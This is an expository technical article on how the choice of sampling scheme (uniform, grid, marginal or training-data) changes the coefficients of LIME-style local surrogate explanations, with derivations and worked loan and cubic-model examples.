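# Sampling strategies for perturbation-based local explanations: uniform, training-data, marginal and grid sampling

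## How is a local explanation built from sampled points?

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. Many models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, have too many parts for anyone to trace a single prediction by eye. One family of methods therefore uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The analyst runs the model on many altered inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula to them, giving the most weight to those close to the input being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known of these methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations).

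An analyst can spread the altered inputs evenly over the range of each feature (a column of the data, such as age), take them from the model's training data, draw each feature separately from its own distribution, or lay them out on a regular grid. This choice can change the formula, and with it the explanation, even when the model and the case stay the same.

A bank might use a model, f, that reads an applicant's yearly income and existing debt and returns a probability of approval. The analyst treats f as a black box, which means querying it at any input without looking inside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for this approach partly because the bank can then switch to another kind of model and keep the same form of explanation. One applicant, with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 20,000, gets a probability of 0.60 and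 wants to know what drove it. This applicant is the instance. The explanation is a surrogate, a simple and usually linear model that imitates f in the instance's neighbourhood.

### From query points to coefficients

Building a local explanation starts with query points, the inputs at which the analyst evaluates f. For tabular data, the Python package LIME generates 5,000 query points by default. The example below uses seven invented points, few enough to follow by hand.

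| Income (thousands) | Debt (thousands) | Model's approval probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

The third column comes from querying the model. Gruber points out in *LIME and Sampling* that because f returns an output for any input, the analyst can in principle collect any number of observations, all free of random error. In practice, computing time limits the number. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees, here 1,000) from 5,000 query points. Explaining a prediction of Inception, an image-recognition network, took them about ten minutes.

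The weights come from a proximity kernel, a function that gives query points near the instance more influence on the fit. LIME's kernel is exponential:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the instance, z is a query point, D is the distance between them, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance. In the table, one unit of distance is 10,000 in either feature, and σ is 2. A point one unit away gets a weight of exp(−1/4) = 0.78, and a point three units away gets exp(−9/4) = 0.11.

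Next the analyst fits the surrogate by weighted least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. For these seven points, with both features in thousands, the result is

g = 0.571 + 0.129 × (income − 50)/10 − 0.140 × (debt − 20)/10

Near this applicant, an extra 10,000 of income is associated with an approval probability about 13 percentage points higher, and an extra 10,000 of debt with one 14 points lower. At the instance itself, the surrogate predicts 0.57 and the model predicts 0.60. This gap is a crude check on local fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's in a stated neighbourhood of the instance.

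Even in this small example, the income coefficient depends on where the points lie. The points at incomes of 40,000 and 60,000 alone would give a slope of 0.140, and those at 20,000 and 80,000 alone would give 0.120. The fitted coefficient of 0.129 combines these two slopes.

*LIME Examples*, a set of lecture slides from Interpretable Machine Learning, goes through the same steps with real credit data. The instance is a 22-year-old woman who wants to borrow 5,951 over 48 months for a radio or television. The black-box model predicts a probability of 0.658 that she is a bad risk. The query points are rows of the training data, and a linear surrogate with five features predicts 0.64 for the same probability.

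### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a single minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

ξ(x) is the explanation of instance x. G is the family of surrogates under consideration, for example all linear models, and g is one member of it. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. For linear surrogates L is the weighted squared loss of the loan example:

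L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the query points. Here z′ is a human-readable version of the query point z, such as a list of the words present in a text. For tabular data, z′ can be z itself. The objective weights each query point but does not specify how to generate the points, so two analysts can minimise the same expression with the same kernel and still fit their surrogates to different data.

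The complexity penalty keeps the surrogate simple enough to read, but it can also make the surrogate less accurate. In Interpretable Machine Learning's *LIME Pitfalls*, a random forest predicts a probability of 0.143 for a credit applicant. A linear surrogate with three features predicts 0.283, nearly double. A surrogate that fits a separate curve to each of nine features predicts 0.148, but the reader then has nine curves to study. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K features. They select these features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimate their coefficients by least squares.

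The Python package fits the explanation with ridge regression unless the user supplies another method. Ridge regression adds the penalty α Σ wⱼ² to the squared loss, where the wⱼ are the coefficients and α is a number that the analyst sets. The penalty grows with the size of the coefficients, so the fit pulls all of them toward zero. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Ridge*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, this reduces the variance of the estimates. In the loan example, α = 1 shrinks the income coefficient from 0.129 to 0.100 and the debt coefficient from −0.140 to −0.085, so income now looks like the stronger influence instead of debt. This again depends on where the points lie. The incomes are more widely spread than the debts, so shrinking the income coefficient raises the squared loss more, and the penalty shrinks it less. With thousands of query points,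 a penalty of this size has little effect unless the kernel gives nearly all of them a weight close to zero.

### Four ways to place the points

The analyst draws the query points from a probability distribution called the sampling distribution. Laugel and colleagues, in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), describe it by its law (its shape), centre and range, and note that each directly affects the explanation.

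Suppose that people with higher incomes in the bank's records also tend to owe more, with a correlation of 0.8, and that each feature follows a bell curve. Applicants with an income more than one standard deviation above average and a debt more than one below, or the reverse, are then very rare. They would sit in two opposite corners of a plot of income against debt. We can compare the sampling schemes by counting how many of 200 query points land in those corners.

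Uniform sampling draws each feature's value at random, with equal probability, between a lower and an upper limit, say three standard deviations either side of the average. The 200 points cover the whole rectangle at roughly the same density, with some clumps and gaps by chance. About 44 of them fall in the two corners.

Grid sampling places the points at evenly spaced values of each feature. Twenty incomes combined with ten debts make 200 points in straight rows over the same rectangle, 42 of them in the corners. Because nothing is random, a second run produces the same points.

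Marginal sampling draws each feature independently from an estimate of its own one-dimensional distribution. In the bank example, it draws an income from the distribution of incomes and a debt from the distribution of debts. Each feature is distributed as it is in the bank's records, but the sample doesn't preserve the relationship between them. The 200 points form a round cloud, densest around the average applicant, and about ten of them fall in the corners.

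Training-data sampling uses observed rows as query points, either unchanged or with added noise. The 200 points form a narrow band in which debt rises with income. Without added noise, an average of fewer than one point falls in the corners.

A query point in such a corner is an off-data point, meaning it lies where the real data have almost no observations. The model still returns a number there, but people disagree about whether it belongs in an explanation. The disagreement goes back to why query points are made up at all. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, argue that the original data do not cover the feature space well enough to show how the model behaves, especially in sparse areas. This conflicts with their other demand, that the new points stay related to the original data so that the surrogate does not describe a region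 irrelevant to the problem. Using observed rows avoids made-up points, but *LIME Pitfalls* notes that it works well only if enough of those rows lie near the instance.

Software seldom lets users choose the sampling method. The Python library ordinal_xai is an exception. Its version of LIME has named settings for grid, uniform and permutation sampling, and the library recommends grid sampling for small feature spaces.

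### Perturbing an input, and what the packages do

Most descriptions of LIME say that it perturbs the input. This is literally true for text, where every query point is a copy of the instance with some words deleted. The textbook chapter *LIME* randomly deletes words from a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". A spam filter gives the variants that keep "channel!" a spam probability of 0.99 and those without it 0.17, so the surrogate assigns that word its only large coefficient. Images work similarly, with patches of pixels greyed out instead of words removed.

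The values in a table row cannot be switched off in this way. An income can only be changed to another value, and someone has to choose that value. Sources share the word "perturb" but describe this step differently. Ribeiro and colleagues describe sampling around the instance, while Gruber and Kopper describe perturbing the dataset.

The packages use yet another method, marginal sampling. Gruber observes that both the Python and the R version estimate a one-dimensional distribution for each feature and draw from it. By default, the Python package centres its draws on the average of the data rather than on the instance. The R package, documented by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty in *Package 'lime'*, starts from bins of each feature's observed values. Gruber objects that the covariance between features is lost entirely. An analyst who has read only the 2016 description could easily mistake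 the query points for slight variations on the applicant, when many of them hardly resemble the applicant.

The default settings also change what a coefficient means. Both packages sort numerical features into bins before fitting. Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019) explain in *bLIMEy* that LIME's coefficient for income then compares incomes in the applicant's own bin with incomes outside it, instead of giving a slope per 10,000.

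### Where the choice enters

The SIPA framework, from *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019), helps show where the choice of sampling scheme fits. It divides methods that explain a model from the outside into four stages. The analyst samples rows of data, intervenes by changing feature values, obtains the model's predictions for the changed rows, and aggregates those predictions into a summary. LIME is unusual because its last stage trains a model of its own. Scholbeck and colleagues still count this as aggregation, reasoning that training condenses a dataset into a function.

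The four schemes differ only in the sampling and intervention stages; prediction and aggregation are the same for all of them. Training-data sampling without noise has no intervention stage, so the rows go to the model unchanged. Marginal sampling replaces every value with a new draw from the same column. Uniform and grid sampling use, at most, the limits of each feature from the data. A reader cannot tell from the list of coefficients which scheme was used.

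Sokol and colleagues similarly treat LIME as one possible combination of replaceable parts, including the sampler, and want users to choose the parts to suit the task. To show how the choice of sampler matters, they used each of four samplers to generate 150 points around one flower in the Iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements from three species. When the instance is far from the line where the model's prediction changes from one species to another, some samplers can have trouble reaching that line. If every sampled point gets the same prediction, the surrogate has nothing to fit. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, also treats sample generation as a separate stage and lists several methods that change it.

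*Introduction to Local Explanations*, in Interpretable Machine Learning, lists questions a local explanation might answer, including why the model gave this output for this input, how it treats similar inputs, and what it would have predicted had the values been different. The bank could answer any of these with its income coefficient of 0.129. But that coefficient is a slope through the model's outputs at seven chosen points, and other points would have given a different slope, so it is unclear which behaviour of the model the coefficients describe.

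## Why do different sampling schemes give different coefficients for the same model?

Two analysts who explain the same prediction with different query points can get different coefficients for two reasons. First, the points are drawn at random, so a second draw of 5,000 points never gives exactly the same fit, although using more points reduces the difference. Second, the coefficients converge to different values under different sampling schemes, so some difference remains however many points the analysts draw.

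Statisticians found the second effect in ordinary regression long before anyone explained black-box models this way. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Halbert White's 1980 work. When the true relationship is curved, the slopes of the best-fitting linear formula depend on where the observations lie, even if the outcome contains no random error. Two studies of the same relationship can then report different slopes just because one had older participants. Most researchers take observations as they occur, but in a local explanation the analyst chooses where they lie.

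### The effective distribution

The sampling distribution and the proximity kernel look like separate choices, but in a large sample only their product affects the surrogate. Write p(z) for the sampling distribution and π(z) for the kernel weight of a query point z. As the number of points grows, the average weighted loss approaches

E_p[ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² ]

where E_p stands for the average over points from p. Halving the weight of some kind of point changes this average exactly as much as drawing that kind of point half as often. So the analyst could drop the weights and draw from another distribution instead:

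q(z) = π(z) · p(z) / Z, with Z = E_p[π(z)]

This q is the effective distribution. Dividing by Z, the average weight, makes its probabilities add up to one. The weighted loss under p equals Z times the unweighted loss under q, and since Z is a constant, the same coefficients minimize both.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li) proves this equivalence for a general framework that includes LIME, and *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) proves it for inputs whose features are either present or absent. With a penalty on the coefficients, the two fits match only if the analyst also divides the penalty by Z. A kernel that gives most points almost no weight therefore acts like a much larger penalty.

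*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) describes GLIME as sampling in proportion to the kernel alone, which is correct only where the sampling distribution p is uniform. It is uniform for images, because LIME keeps or removes each patch with equal probability. Tan and colleagues show that the effective distribution then keeps each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). This probability is 73% at a kernel width of σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, which they give as LIME's default for images, the effective distribution removes any given patch about once in nine million draws.

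For tabular data p is seldom flat. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, work out the product for one feature with a normal sampling distribution, mean μ and variance s². They write the kernel as exp(−D²/(2ν²)), which is LIME's exponential kernel with σ² = 2ν². The effective distribution around an instance x is again normal, with

mean = (ν²μ + s²x) / (ν² + s²) and variance = ν²s² / (ν² + s²)

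Suppose an applicant's income is two standard deviations above average and ν is half a standard deviation. The effective mean is then 1.6 standard deviations above average, so the surrogate describes people who earn somewhat less than the applicant. Uniform sampling over three standard deviations either side, with the same kernel, gives an effective mean of about 2.0, because it samples average and high incomes equally often.

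### The population formula

With the weights folded into q, finding the surrogate becomes ordinary least squares. The analyst minimises

E_q[ (f(x) − b₀ − b·x)² ]

over the intercept b₀ and the list of coefficients b. Setting the derivative with respect to b₀ to zero gives b₀ = E_q[f] − b·E_q[x], so the surrogate passes through the average query point. Setting the derivatives with respect to b to zero and inserting this b₀ gives Cov_q(x) b = Cov_q(x, f), and therefore

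b = Cov_q(x)⁻¹ Cov_q(x, f)

Cov_q(x) is the matrix of the features' variances and covariances, and Cov_q(x, f) lists each feature's covariance with the model's output. For a single feature, the formula is covariance divided by variance. The inverse exists only if every feature varies across the query points and none is an exact linear combination of the others. If debt were 40% of income at every query point, infinitely many pairs of coefficients for debt and income would fit equally well.

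Garreau and von Luxburg (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, 2020) prove that the fitted coefficients approach such a limit for the default version of LIME, which bins the features. Their argument also applies to unbinned features. The least-squares solution depends on averages, over the query points, of the features' products with each other and with f. By the law of large numbers, these averages converge as the sample grows, so the solution does too.

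In the loan example from the previous section, the seven weights sum to 4.33, so the effective distribution puts 23% of its probability on the applicant, 18% on each of the four near points and 2.4% on each of the two far ones. Under this distribution, income in units of 10,000 has a variance of 0.799 and a covariance of 0.103 with the approval probability. It is also uncorrelated with debt, so the formula gives income a coefficient of 0.103/0.799 = 0.129, as before.

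When f is curved, Buja and colleagues interpret such a coefficient as a weighted average of the slopes from the average point to each observation, with weights that grow with the square of the distance. In the loan example, the incomes of 20,000 and 80,000 together hold under 5% of the effective distribution but account for 55% of the income coefficient, because they lie three times as far out as the near points and so get nine times the weight per unit of probability. A small amount of probability far from the instance can therefore have a large effect on the explanation.

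### If the model is linear

Suppose f(x) = a + c·x. Then Cov_q(x, f) = Cov_q(x) c, so the surrogate's coefficients are b = Cov_q(x)⁻¹ Cov_q(x, f) = c for every effective distribution q with enough spread to make Cov_q(x) invertible. Uniform, grid, marginal and training-data sampling therefore all return the model's own coefficients. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) turns this into a sanity check that an explanation method should be able to recover the model if it belongs to the class of surrogates. LIME with binned features returns coefficients that are only proportional to the model's, by a factor that depends on the bins.

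A ridge penalty can disturb this agreement, but the package's default penalty of 1 has little effect. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear model, with 5,000 query points and a wide kernel, and found the results indistinguishable from those of plain least squares.

Dropping features changes the coefficients more. Take f = 2x₁ + x₂, where both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, and suppose LIME's feature selection keeps only x₁. Under training-data sampling without a kernel, the coefficient of x₁ becomes 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, because it also includes the part of x₂'s effect that is correlated with x₁. Under uniform, marginal or grid sampling, x₁ and x₂ are independent, so the coefficient stays at 2.

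So even for a linear model, a short explanation depends on the sampling scheme. Both coefficients are correct. The 2.9 is the best prediction of how much f differs between two real people who differ by one unit in x₁, and the 2 is how much f changes when x₁ increases by one unit and x₂ stays fixed.

### If the model is curved or has interactions

Let f(x) = x². If the query points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Between 0 and 3, the slope is 3. Between −3 and 3, it is zero because the falling half of the curve cancels the rising half. No single line fits the whole curve, so the effective distribution determines which part of it the line approximates.

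Interactions between features also make the coefficients depend on the sampling scheme, even when f is linear in each feature separately. Suppose f = x₁ · x₂ and the query points vary independently in the two features. The coefficient of x₁ is then the average value of x₂ among the query points. If x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, a scheme centred on the average applicant and one centred on a heavily indebted applicant would give income different coefficients.

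Buja and colleagues state the general rule that the slopes depend on the distribution of the features if and only if the response is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses this dependence to define a misspecified regression. For a curved f, some pairs of distributions must therefore give different slopes, but other pairs may give the same ones. For f = x², every distribution symmetric around zero gives a slope of zero, whether it is uniform, normal or a grid. Getting the same coefficients from three sampling schemes therefore does not show that the model is linear.

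Han and colleagues prove a related result, which they call a no free lunch theorem. If a surrogate is accurate over one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the same class could achieve over the whole input space. The proof finds the input where the chosen surrogate does worst and builds a neighbourhood that includes it. The theorem rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, but the bad neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody cares about.

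Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest on artificial data shaped like two interlocking half-moons, then used LIME to explain three predictions from different parts of the plot. The forest's boundary between the two classes runs in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three linear boundaries had similar slopes, close to the overall trend of the data. LIME had drawn its query points from the whole dataset each time, and its default kernel was too wide to separate the three regions.

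### If the features are independent

When the features vary independently of one another under the effective distribution, all covariances between them are zero and the population formula splits into separate pieces:

bⱼ = Cov_q(xⱼ, f) / Var_q(xⱼ)

Each coefficient is the slope from a regression of f on that feature alone. The other features still affect it because, at a given income, the regression averages f's output over the query points' debts.

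An unused feature now gets a coefficient of exactly zero. If f ignores xⱼ, its output depends only on the other features, which are independent of xⱼ, so the covariance in the numerator is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove the same for LIME's default binned version, apart from sampling noise.

Uniform sampling, marginal sampling and a full grid all make the features independent, but the features stay independent after weighting only if the kernel factors into one term per feature. A Gaussian kernel does, because exp(−(u² + v²)) = exp(−u²) · exp(−v²). The kernel exp(−D/σ), where D is the unsquared straight-line distance, does not.

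Features in training data are usually correlated, so a linear surrogate can give weight to a feature the model ignores. For example, the model f = x₁² ignores x₂ and outputs 0, 1 and 4 on three training rows with (x₁, x₂) equal to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The surrogate x₁ + 2x₂ fits these outputs perfectly, and the unused feature gets the larger coefficient because x₂ rises just where the curve steepens. If the analyst instead queries all six combinations of the same values, x₁ gets a coefficient of 2 and x₂ gets zero.

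Correlation between features is not enough to give an unused feature a nonzero coefficient. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies a variant of LIME that draws query points from a normal distribution around the instance and uses no kernel, bins or penalty. It shows that each coefficient tends to the average, over the sampling distribution, of the partial derivative of the model f with respect to that feature. This follows from Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution by which Cov(x, f) = Cov(x) · E[∇f], where ∇f is the gradient, or vector of partial derivatives. The result holds for any invertible covariance matrix. An unused feature has a partial derivative of zero everywhere, so its coefficient tends to zero even when the sampled features are strongly correlated, provided they are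 normally distributed.

The zero also applies only to features that f never uses. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that a sound local method should also ignore features that play no role at the instance, and that LIME does not. They consider a model in which one feature decides which of two linear formulas applies. Suppose a bank's model counts a co-signer's income only when debt exceeds 40,000, and our applicant owes 20,000. If the features are independent and 30% of the effective distribution lies above 40,000, the co-signer's income gets a coefficient equal to 30% of its slope above that threshold, although it does not affect this applicant's result.

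Amoukou and Brunel also ran LIME on a switching model and report non-zero scores for two features, x₁ and x₃. By the values they list, both features have coefficients of zero on either side of the switch, so the model uses neither. Under independent sampling, their LIME coefficients would approach zero as the sample grows, so the non-zero scores could come from sampling noise but not from the switch.

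### If the kernel narrows

Close to the instance, a smooth f is nearly equal to its tangent plane. The population formula recovers any linear function exactly, so only the remainder can make the coefficients differ from the gradient. Within a neighbourhood of width h, the remainder is of order h² and its covariance with a feature is of order h³. Dividing by the feature's variance, which is of order h², leaves an error of order h, so the coefficients tend to the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. Gaudel and colleagues state this for any family of continuous distributions that concentrates on the instance.

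This limit is the same for uniform, marginal and training-data sampling, provided each has a continuous density that is positive at the instance. Any such density is almost constant within a small enough neighbourhood, so the kernel alone determines the shape of the effective distribution. However, a finite set of training rows only approximates a density, and a very narrow kernel gives meaningful weight to only a few of them.

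The gradient is not always useful. A random forest is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and Gaudel and colleagues note that a sufficiently local surrogate then has coefficients of zero. LIME's default bins also lead to zeros, but for a different reason. As the kernel narrows, nearly all the weight goes to query points that share every bin with the instance, and the binned features do not vary among those points.

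Real kernels are seldom narrow enough for the limit to apply, so the coefficients still depend on kernel width. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on 1,000 German credit records and computed LIME coefficients at two kernel widths, the median distance between records and half that distance. One in five coefficients changed sign between the two widths, though some of those changes may be sampling noise, since two runs at the same width also differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes more generally that locality is a modelling assumption about which perturbations should count as nearby.

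### One model, five sampling schemes

A small example shows all of this in numbers. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)³

and let the instance be the origin, where f = 0. In the training data both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The gradient at the origin is (1, 0), because the cubic term is flat there.

Start with training-data sampling, no kernel and an unlimited supply of rows. Write d for the difference x₁ − x₂. Its variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, and for a normal variable E[d⁴] is three times the squared variance, here 0.12. Since x₁ equals half the sum of the features plus half their difference, and the sum is independent of d, the covariance of x₁ with d³ is 0.12/2 = 0.06. That of x₂ is −0.06. Adding the covariances with the linear term x₁ gives

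Cov(x₁, f) = 1 + 0.06 = 1.06
Cov(x₂, f) = 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84

The inverse of the covariance matrix has 1/0.19 on its diagonal and −0.9/0.19 off it, where 0.19 = 1 − 0.9². So

b₁ = (1.06 − 0.9 × 0.84) / 0.19 = 1.6
b₂ = (0.84 − 0.9 × 1.06) / 0.19 = −0.6

The other schemes need less work. Swapping the two features leaves each of these sampling distributions unchanged. The swap reverses the sign of d but not of the sum x₁ + x₂, so neither d nor d³ has any correlation with the sum. The best linear approximation to d³ is therefore a multiple of d alone, k·d, with

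k = E[d⁴] / E[d²]

The linear term x₁ adds 1 to the first coefficient, so the coefficients are (1 + k, −k). If the features are independent and symmetric around zero, with variance m₂ and average fourth power m₄, then E[d²] = 2m₂ and E[d⁴] = 2m₄ + 6m₂². For uniform sampling on [−3, 3], m₂ = 3 and m₄ = 16.2, so k = E[d⁴]/E[d²] = 86.4/6 = 14.4. The 7-by-7 grid uses the whole numbers from −3 to 3 for each feature, and the 3-by-3 grid uses −3, 0 and 3.

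The last column of the table adds a Gaussian kernel with ν = 0.5.

| Sampling scheme | E[d²] | E[d⁴] | Coefficients, no kernel | Coefficients, kernel width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, correlation 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.12 | (1.6, −0.6) | (1.43, −0.43) |
| Independent normal marginals | 2 | 12 | (7, −6) | (2.2, −1.2) |
| Uniform on [−3, 3] | 6 | 86.4 | (15.4, −14.4) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| 7-by-7 grid | 8 | 152 | (20, −19) | (2.7, −1.7) |
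| 3-by-3 grid | 12 | 324 | (28, −27) | – |
| Gradient at the instance | | | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Without a kernel, the coefficient of x₁ ranges from 1.6 to 28 for the same model and instance. The apparent influence of x₂ also varies. With training-data sampling, x₂ appears less than half as influential as x₁. With either grid, the two features appear to have almost equally strong but opposite effects. According to the gradient, x₂ has no influence.

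The coefficients differ because of the cubic term. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ are rarely far apart. Their difference d has a standard deviation of 0.45, so its cube is usually small. Uniform sampling and the grids also cover the corners where one feature is near 3 and the other near −3. At (3, −3), which is more than 13 standard deviations from typical training data, the cubic term is 216. The coarser grid has steeper coefficients because two of the nine points in the 3-by-3 grid are such corners, compared with two of the 49 in the 7-by-7 grid.

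The rows differ because each surrogate is the best linear approximation to f over its own effective distribution, not because any row contains a computing error. Each surrogate does badly over the other distributions. On the training distribution, the surrogate with coefficients (1.6, −0.6) has a root-mean-square error of 0.22, while the one with (7, −6) has an error of 2.4. With independent normal features the order reverses, and the errors are 10.3 and 6.9 respectively. The gradient has an error of 0.35 on the training distribution, so it also summarizes the training data less well than the first surrogate. More query points would only bring each fit closer to its own row of the table.

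The kernel brings the rows much closer together. For the normal distributions, the reciprocal of d's variance after weighting is the sum of the reciprocals of its variance under the kernel alone, 1/0.5 = 2, and under the sampling distribution. For the training data this gives 5 + 2 = 7, so the variance of d falls from 0.2 to 1/7 and k = 3/7 = 0.43. For independent normals the variance falls from 2 to 0.4, and k = 1.2. Uniform sampling adds practically nothing to the kernel's 2, which leaves a variance of 0.5 and k = 1.5. The coefficients of x₁ still range from 1.43 to 2.7, nearly a factor of two.

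At a kernel width of 0.1, the three continuous schemes almost agree, with coefficients for x₁ between 1.05 and 1.06. The 7-by-7 grid's coefficients have settled at (2, −1). Its nearest points are one unit from the instance, so it measures how f changes over one unit, however narrow the kernel becomes. The 3-by-3 grid has the same problem over three units.

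## What does the explanation reflect when the points cover the feature ranges evenly?

Uniform and grid sampling need only a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Inside those limits, every combination of values counts equally, however rare it is in the data. Once the grid is fine enough, the two schemes give nearly the same surrogate. In the cubic example above, the coefficient of x₁ is 15.4 under uniform sampling, 20 on the 7-by-7 grid, and 15.7 on a grid with 101 values per feature.

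The surrogate then describes the model as a function over a box. Take one feature, drawn uniformly between l and u, with no kernel. Its coefficient is still covariance divided by variance, and writing the covariance in terms of the model's slope f′(t) at each value t gives

b = ∫ w(t) f′(t) dt, with w(t) = 6(t − l)(u − t) / (u − l)³

So the coefficient is a weighted average of the model's slopes, with weights that are highest in the middle of the range and fall to zero at both limits. If the model jumps by J at some value t, as a decision tree does, the jump adds J · w(t) to the coefficient. With several features, f′ is the slope after averaging the model's output over the full ranges of the other features.

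The coefficients depend on the model and the feature limits, but not on where the data lie between those limits. Two branches of a bank with very different customers would get the same coefficients if they used the same model and limits. The coefficients don't depend on the instance either, so every applicant gets the same explanation unless the method uses a kernel or samples from a box around the instance.

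### Setting the limits

The smallest and largest values in the data are the easiest limits to find, but a single outlier can move them a long way. Suppose 999 of a bank's 1,000 applicants earn between 20,000 and 120,000 and one earns a million. The model's approval probability rises steadily from 0 at an income of 20,000 to 0.8 at 100,000 and then stays flat. With an upper limit of 120,000, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.090 per 10,000 of income. With an upper limit of a million, only a tenth of the query points fall within the range of the other 999 incomes, and the coefficient drops to 0.0019.

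A kernel helps, as long as the outlier does not widen it too. If the analyst rescales every feature to between 0 and 1 before measuring distances, a kernel width of 0.1 corresponds to 10,000 in income without the outlier and 98,000 with it.

Setting bin limits at quantiles does not fully solve the problem. Gruber explains that the R version of LIME does this by default, then picks a bin at random and draws a value uniformly inside it. With four bins and a 75th percentile of 80,000, a quarter of the draws would spread evenly between 80,000 and a million. About 96% of those would exceed every real income except the highest. Cutting the range at the 1st and 99th percentiles avoids this, although an unusual applicant may then lie outside the sampled range.

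Sometimes the task itself sets the limits of the feature ranges. *A Methodology for Effective Surrogate Learning in Complex Optimization* (Harada, Alba and Luque, 2026) builds surrogates for a city traffic simulator. Each adjustable phase of a traffic light lasts between 4 and 60 seconds, and a city could try any combination of durations, so deciding which combinations are reasonable doesn't require a dataset of past plans.

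A third option is to take points from a box around the instance. In *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023) look for changes that leave a prediction roughly the same. They vary one feature at a time over an evenly spaced grid until the prediction leaves a chosen interval, and the values at which it does so set the sides of the box. They then use either the training rows inside the box or new points drawn uniformly from it. They say they use new points because they want to be faithful to the model rather than to the process that generated the data.

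One example is a 22-year-old customer who wants to borrow €4,000 over 30 months and whom the model rates a moderate risk. Loans in the training data range from €276 to €18,424, but the rating stays the same only between €2,127 and €8,424, about a third of that range. The box covers all ages from 19 to 75.

A box of fixed width can extend past the data when it is centred near the edge. This customer is 22, so a box reaching ten years either side would include children of 12. Cutting the box off at 19 moves its centre to 25.5, so most of the query points would be older than the customer. Laugel and colleagues change both the shape and position of the sampling region, drawing uniformly from a ball at the model's decision boundary.

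### When even coverage is useful

Even coverage suits a model that is meant to hold for any combination of inputs. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, contrast models built from known processes, such as the flow of water through a river basin, with models learned from data. Analysts can reasonably query a process-based model across its whole input space. A learned model is usually trained on correlated features, so large parts of its input space contain little or no training data, and its outputs there do not reflect any real process.

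They acknowledge the counterargument that those outputs are still what the model predicts, which is enough for some diagnostic purposes. A bank would want queries across the whole range if it were checking whether its model ever lowers the approval probability as income rises, or if it were about to lend to people unlike its past customers. The same queries can be a distraction when the bank is explaining an ordinary applicant's result. In the earlier example with correlated incomes and debts, more than a fifth of the uniform points fell in corners with almost no real applicants.

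Random uniform points can also miss a narrow region where the model's output changes sharply. Madhikermi, Malhi and Främling tested this in *Context-specific sampling method for contextual explanations*, using contextual importance and utility, which measures how much the output changes as one feature varies. Their artificial model had a spike when the first feature was between 2,990 and 3,005 and the second was above 13. Uniform sampling did not find the spike until they used 250 points, while a sampler that follows the training data found it with 50.

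The result depends heavily on how the data was built. In 400 of the 600 rows, the first feature had a standard deviation of 800, which suggests a range of about 4,800. A uniform draw would then land in the 15-unit spike about once in 320 draws, so even 250 draws would have only a 54% chance of hitting it. In the other 200 rows, the first feature was almost exactly 3,000 and the second was spread evenly between 11 and 18, which put about a quarter of the training data inside the spike. A spike in an empty part of the range would have been much harder for the paper's sampler to hit.

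### The cost of a full grid

A grid removes the randomness of sampling, but its size grows exponentially with the number of features. A full grid with k values for each of d features needs k^d queries, so a grid with ten values for each of ten features needs ten billion. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 5,000 queries to a random forest took about three seconds. At that speed, ten billion queries would take about 69 days.

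With a limit of 5,000 queries, a grid over ten features can include only two values of each feature, which takes 1,024 queries. Three values would take 59,049. Two values show how the model's output differs between the ends of a feature's range, but not whether it curves in between.

Kamath (2023), in *Intelligent Sampling for Surrogate Modeling, Hyperparameter Optimization, and Data Analysis*, points out two more drawbacks of grids. The analyst cannot choose an arbitrary number of points, or add a few later, without breaking the pattern. A grid also repeats the same few values of each feature. If the bank's model ignores debt, a grid of 20 incomes and ten debts requires 200 queries but produces only 20 different outputs.
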